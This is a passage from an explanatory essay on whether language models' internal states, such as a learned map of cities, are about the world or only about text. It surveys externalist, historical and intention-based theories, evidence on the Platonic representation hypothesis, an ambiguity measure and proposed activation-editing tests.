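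Connecting a finished model to tools would not alone be enough on a historical theory, because the results have to affect what the model is disposed to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that this can happen temporarily, when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. On their view, an agent that changes its route after learning that a road is closed might acquire the relevant function for the duration of the task.

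They don't think training on images or sounds would solve the problem by itself. A network that learned to predict recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done since birth would have far richer data than a text-only model, but its task would still be to predict recordings.

### Borrowing reference from other people

Historical theories usually also require a causal link between a state and the thing it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this link can pass through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned about it from others. Similarly, cities affect what people write, which in turn affects a language model's states. The octopus arguably has the same kind of link to coconuts, through the people who sent the messages.

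Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, rely even more on external links. They defend externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. For example, two people with the same internal organisation have beliefs about different liquids if one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. They think existing versions of externalism are too closely tied to human biology and ways of life, so they try to make them general enough to cover AI.

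Their main example is an imaginary credit-scoring network that labels a customer, Lucie, "high risk". They propose that the output refers to Lucie if she is the dominant causal source of the information the network received about her, even if some of it is false. Applied to the map, a state would be about Rome if Rome is the dominant source of the information behind it. The state would still be about Rome if it put the city in Spain, so the theory allows for error. The model's success also matters much less on this theory, since a poor model's states could be about Rome too.

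It is hard to decide which source is dominant. Cappelen and Dever say this depends on which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge. Suppose a forecasting system receives data about the whole American economy but comes to rely mostly on data from California. Whether its forecasts are about the United States or California may depend on what its users care about. This is a reasonable way to interpret a useful machine, but it makes content depend partly on the interpreters, so it does not fully support the claim that the system's states are about something regardless of how people interpret them.

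### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these outputs have no literal meaning because what someone says depends on their intentions, and language models lack the intentions needed. For example, if Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. On their view, we can still learn from a model's outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them, as we might treat an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence.

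Even if this is right about words, a state inside a model could still be about a city. A rat's place cells may represent its location even though the rat doesn't intend to tell anyone where it is.

But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that any beliefs a model has are about statistical relations between tokens. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever the word means. This is true when the word first enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so their activations can differ depending on the meaning.

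Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, whose speakers write exactly what English speakers write but mean something completely different. Training on English* would produce the same model, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to what text means. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the model's parameters alone determine what its states are about, but less of a problem for externalists, who already accept that two people with the same internal organisation can have beliefs about different liquids.

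A better objection to Cappelen and Dever is that not every effect of a cause represents that cause. A city causes the wear on its pavements, for example, but the wear doesn't represent the city. An externalist therefore needs to explain what besides causation makes a model's state a representation. An obvious candidate is the way the model uses the state.

### Agreement between models

Another argument that models represent the world starts from similarities between different models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models come to have similar internal states because they all approximate the same reality. Researchers can compare a text model with an image model by giving the text model a set of captions and the image model the matching photographs. The models are aligned if they treat the same pairs as similar,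 for instance if both put a beach closer to a harbour than to a kitchen.

The evidence for growing alignment is disputed. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, which gives larger models more chances to match by accident. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for similarities that would arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction, but larger models still agreed more about which items were closest to each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction may have removed the growth in overall similarity.

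In July 2026 Landau and Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argued that alignment would not, in any case, show what the models represent. They use a problem Jerry Fodor raised about mental states, the same one that arose for the red wall and the white wall in red light. If two models both respond to dogs and also to horses in poor light, their agreement doesn't tell us whether they are mistaking horses for dogs or correctly representing "dog or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren recommend studying how a model uses its states and how those states contribute to its successes and failures.

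Alignment between text and image models suggests a common cause, and the world is the obvious one. But a text model that tracked only word statistics could also align with an image model that tracked the things in photographs, because we expect word statistics to mirror the world to some extent.

### Measuring ambiguity

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) proposes a measure of how far a network's structure determines what its parts represent. The ambiguity of a representation R is H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I once we know R. The ambiguity is zero if only one interpretation is possible, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten are equally likely.

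Lässig tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits and have one output neuron for each digit. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only how similar their incoming connections were to one another. Lässig compared these similarities with the average pattern from five networks whose neurons were already labelled, and looked for the best match among all 3,628,800 possible orders. This identified every neuron in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, but only 38% in networks trained without it, compared with 10% by chance.

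Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so by this measure, equally successful systems can differ greatly in how clearly their structure shows what their parts stand for.

The method is less useful for deciding whether a state is about text or the world. Lässig knew that the neurons stood for ten digits and only had to match neurons to digits. A similar test might show that a state in the language model fits Rome better than Oslo. But if the word "Rome" has the same place among words as the city has among cities, the test could not show whether the state is about the word or the city.

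### Tests that could separate the answers

Williams proposes looking at cases where word statistics don't match the facts. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. If matching the true capitals helps more, this favours the view that the states are about the world, and the opposite result favours the view that they are about text. For a model with only pre-training, performance should mean predicting text well, even if the text is false, while for a model trained to be truthful it should mean giving true answers.

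A similar test of the map could use two towns that are close together but on opposite sides of a closed border, so that people rarely mention them together. Moving the network's states for the two towns closer together would improve the match with geography but worsen the match with the text.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of such a test on two other language models. Pushing a model's activations away from those a probe associated with a city's true coordinates made the model much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. This is some evidence that the models use states that correspond to location. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text. They also did not compare these edits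 with edits based on word statistics. The edits may also have changed which country the model associated with the city, rather than its position on a map. Williams concludes that nobody has yet shown that any language model meets the conditions for representing the world.

If changing the map never affected a model's answers, the map would probably be a by-product that represents nothing for the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that any beliefs a model had would be about tokens can be tested differently. They describe an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary with the properties of those things, and an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour. Researchers might find that a model has separate states for the two kinds of bat. If those states controlled what the model wrote, and varied with facts about the animals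 and the equipment in ways that word statistics could not explain, it would be hard to deny by this standard that the model had beliefs about bats.
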